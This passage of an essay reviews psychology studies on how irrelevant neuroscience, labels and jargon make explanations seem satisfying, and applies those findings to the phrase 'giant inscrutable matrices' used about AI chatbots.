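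In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues used this example and 17 others to show what became known as the seductive allure of neuroscience. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), irrelevant neuroscience in the 2008 study raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not do so among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was added.

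Väth and colleagues then ran an online study whose plan they had published beforehand. They hoped for 1,000 participants and got 430, who gave 1,624 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. As expected, people preferred good explanations to bad ones, and the neuroscience helped mainly with people who had less expertise. The study's statistical model shows how large these effects were. It describes how the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale change when an explanation includes neuroscience:

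change in log-odds = 0.326 − 0.446 × e

where e is a person's expertise, in standard deviations above the average. Converting the result back to odds gives a figure for each level of expertise.

| Expertise | People | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High-school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
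| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

Replacing a bad explanation with a good one doubled the odds. For people with no more than a high-school diploma, adding an irrelevant remark about the brain raised the odds at least as much. The figures for the lowest and highest education levels are rough, because the groups are small and the model assumes equal steps between levels. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, Väth and colleagues found no sign that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones.

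They also report a classroom exercise in which 887 students of biology and biochemistry each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. Adding neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2, and hardly changed the rating of the bad one. Individual classes varied so much that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students, which is a reason not to put much weight on the 22 students in the 2008 study.

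The overall effect doesn't depend on such small groups, though. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with 13,800 people and found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. A separate claim, that pictures of brains make explanations more convincing, has less support. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it.

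### Details from a more fundamental science

Describing a language model as matrices is similar to the remark about the frontal lobe in that both move down to a lower level of detail. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor tested whether people generally find such detail attractive. According to Ammerman's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, they ranked the sciences by how often the fields cite one another, from the social sciences through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They then added irrelevant detail from a more fundamental science to good and bad explanations, for example by adding chemistry to an explanation of how a cell behaves.

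Undergraduates and people recruited online preferred versions with the extra detail, whether the explanation was good or bad. Weisberg emphasised that participants could still tell good explanations from bad ones, and called this the strongest and most consistent result.

*Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) tested whether training protects people, using 580 participants with graduate training in six sciences and in philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. In Väth and colleagues' own online study, which included many people without such training, the averages were 0.89 and 0.20. Experts seem better at noticing when an explanation adds no information, although their ratings of bad explanations varied widely.

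### Names that seem to explain

Molière mocked doctors who said that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) asked whether people find such explanations better than ones without a label, and whether they might have a good reason to.

In one story, a man named Randy takes a valuable painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Participants read the explanation that Randy tends to imitate others and obey commands. Half of them also read that this tendency was called Depathapy, a name the researchers had invented. Each of three experiments had 160 participants, who rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The effect size in the table is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the name accounts for.

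| What Randy has | With the name | Without the name | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 | 0.073 |
| A condition defined by the tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| A condition that causes the tendency | 4.08 | About 4.3 | Not significant |

The figure of 4.3 is an estimate because the paper is inconsistent. It lists 3.74, but it also reports that mentioning a cause raised the rating of the unnamed explanation by 0.41 standard deviations, or about three-quarters of a point, from 3.58. That would make the rating about 4.3, which fits the paper's other tests.

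Giffin and colleagues conclude that people treat a name as a sign that a cause exists, so the name adds nothing once the explanation mentions a cause. Other answers from the first experiment support this. People who saw the name agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause (4.21 against 3.73), and they blamed Randy less for taking the painting (4.55 against 5.40).

On a charitable reading, the participants were wrong about Depathapy only because psychologists had made it up. Doctors don't usually name a condition unless its cases seem to have something in common, so someone who hears an unfamiliar diagnosis has some reason to suspect a cause.

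Research on familiar names makes the charitable reading harder to accept. *Explaining without Information* (Hemmatian and Sloman, 2019) reports four experiments in which people preferred explanations that used a commonly used label, even when the label only named the thing it was meant to explain. The preference remained when the less common label came from a group of expert discoverers. In the last two experiments, most people could not report that common use had affected their judgement. Hemmatian and Sloman suggest that people rely on common use because when a community uses a word, it often does know something useful. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the strength of the preference is unclear.

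A follow-up, *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, found that commonly used labels led people to believe in a cause even after the researchers had told them there was none. The participants therefore can't have been making a reasonable guess about missing information. Mental-health professionals also preferred common labels, although they tended to find all the uninformative explanations unsatisfactory.

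### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Technical terms might work like names, by suggesting that somebody knows the details. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One explanation was about sweets that give off light when crushed. The circular version was that crushing the sweets can result in visible light. For a version with jargon, the researchers added that charged leptons collide and release electromagnetic waves. They also wrote fuller explanations, with and without jargon, that described the steps in between.

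The table shows how much jargon changed the average ratings in the first three experiments, each with about 730 people.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
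| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The three changes of 0.10 or less are not statistically significant. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it never made an explanation easier to understand. Even for the circular explanations, jargon accounted for only about 2% of the variation in satisfaction, so differences between people and topics mattered far more.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. When asked directly, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon than in those without it. The same happened with made-up words such as "dryholysis", from which nobody could have learned anything. Jargon also made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but only the circular ones became more satisfying, so perceived expertise can't fully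 explain the effect.

The advantage of jargon shrank when people had to do more than read the explanation. In one experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then tried to write their own. Their satisfaction with the explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. A follow-up question about the missing steps also reduced the advantage.

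Cruz and Lombrozo don't regard the effect as necessarily irrational. A person may treat "charged leptons" as a placeholder for something physicists understand, and jargon also made people more willing to defer to experts. That seems sensible if experts understand the matter. It is less sensible for the inside of a neural network, where a technical term may stand for something nobody has worked out.

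### Explaining why somebody believes something

Satisfaction is only indirectly related to what people conclude. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo (2020) asked about confidence, which is closer to what matters for the listener in the earlier calculation. They examined whether a scientific explanation of a belief makes people doubt it, as a newspaper seemed to imply when it reported that belief in God was "just a chemical reaction".

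In the first experiment, 173 people read about Michael, who believes, for example, that there is a God. A scan shows activity in a certain part of his brain when he states this belief. Michael then reads one of three facts about that part of the brain. Participants judged how his confidence in the belief should change, from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more confident).

| What Michael learns about the brain activity | Suggested change in confidence |
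|---|---|
| It usually accompanies true beliefs | +1.36 |
| It usually accompanies beliefs on that subject | +0.83 |
| It usually accompanies false beliefs | −0.40 |

The kind of information Michael received accounted for about a quarter of the variation in answers, a large effect. Participants sensibly responded to evidence about whether the activity accompanied true beliefs. But they also thought Michael should become more confident on learning that the activity accompanies religious beliefs. This should not change his confidence, because the activity would accompany those beliefs whether or not God exists.

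The researchers suspected that people took this information to mean that Michael's brain was working properly. In a second experiment, 107 people read an explicit statement that the activity was unrelated to whether a belief was true. They still thought Michael should become more confident if the brain region was working normally (+0.75), but not if it was working abnormally (−0.06). A third experiment, with 258 people, used explanations from genetics and psychology as well as neuroscience and found a similar but weaker effect (+0.34 and −0.17).

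"Normal" can mean common or working as it should, so a fourth experiment separated the two. Whether the brain activity was common made no difference to the 196 participants' answers. They thought Michael should become more confident in God's existence if the activity came from a system doing what it evolved to do (+0.39), and less confident if it came from a defect (−0.45). Plunkett and colleagues had excluded slightly more people than they kept, nearly all for misreading the story, but the pattern was the same when they included everyone who finished.

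So people lost confidence in a belief when its explanation implied that the process behind it was unreliable or defective, not merely because the explanation was lower-level. If they judge machines similarly, telling them that a chatbot multiplies matrices may do little to lower their opinion of it, but describing the matrices in a way that suggests a fault may lower it more. The experiments didn't test this, and people may not think a machine has a proper way of working as a brain does.

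The question may also have encouraged a change, since people asked how a fact should affect Michael's confidence may reasonably suspect that it should have some effect. Plunkett and colleagues partly addressed this in a fifth experiment, in which 539 people only had to assess a supposed discovery. Atheists were more sceptical of a discovery linking atheism to abnormal brain activity than of one linking it to normal activity. Believers showed no clear pattern.

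### Different words for an automated system

The experiment closest to the dispute about AI is reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", and asked what they associated with it. One set of questions measured complexity, defined as how hard people believe a thing is to understand.

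People rated artificial intelligence as more complex than an automated system, a decision support system or a computer. The choice of term accounted for 11% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 44% for familiarity and 18% for how capable the thing seemed. But the term did not significantly affect whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

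In a second experiment, 622 people read about a factory that assigns maintenance work or a call centre that evaluates its staff. Either a human manager or a system called by one of six names made the decision. Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". The statistical model did best of the six when it evaluated staff and worst when it assigned maintenance. On a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just, the name made no difference.

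These results show that wording affects people's responses, but they don't show that people overreact to it. Participants in the first experiment had only the word to go on, and the words mean different things, so someone who thinks machine learning is less familiar than a computer has made no mistake. The second experiment is better evidence because the rest of the story stayed the same, but even there "robot" and "statistical model" could reasonably bring different systems to mind.

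The ten terms did not include "neural network", "black box" or any phrase containing "inscrutable", so the experiment can't show how much such phrases change people's views about whether anyone could understand a system.

### Applying the results to neural networks

Suppose somebody asks why nobody can explain a chatbot's answer, and is told that the chatbot is a set of giant inscrutable matrices. "Inscrutable" is circular here, since it means that people can't understand the thing, and "matrices" adds a technical term from a lower level. This reply is very close to the kind of explanation that Cruz and Lombrozo's participants found more satisfying with jargon than without. A layperson might therefore accept it too easily and not ask what researchers have tried, or whether other systems would be any clearer.

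The prediction is about how good the answer feels. It doesn't imply that the person will think the chatbot is harder to understand, which is 1a3orn's worry. In most of these experiments, irrelevant detail made explanations seem better to people, so the word "matrices" might even make some listeners feel they now understand the system.

Giffin and colleagues' experiments on names are relevant to Wentworth's argument. They suggest that if a researcher says a model wrote about the Pope because its "Catholicism neuron" was active, the name may make people assume a cause that nobody has demonstrated. But the experiments tested only explanations of unusual human behaviour, and Giffin and colleagues warn that the effect may not extend to other subjects. Asking people to write out how the neuron produced the text would probably weaken that assumption, much as reading code before seeing its variable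 names seemed to keep some programmers from being misled by a name.

Expertise may protect people only partly. Irrelevant neuroscience did not impress neuroscientists, so the word "matrices" is unlikely to impress engineers who work with matrices every day. But mental-health professionals still preferred the labels in common use, and the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" became common among people who write about AI safety.

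A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same account of a chatbot and of how little anyone can explain about it, but include the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" in only half the copies. They could then ask how likely it is that people will be able to explain the chatbot's answers in ten years, and whether a different kind of system with the same abilities would be easier to explain. Both groups would know the same facts, so if their answers to the first question differed, the phrase would have changed people's expectations without giving them evidence. If their answers to the second differed, the phrase would have led people to infer that other kinds of systems are clearer.
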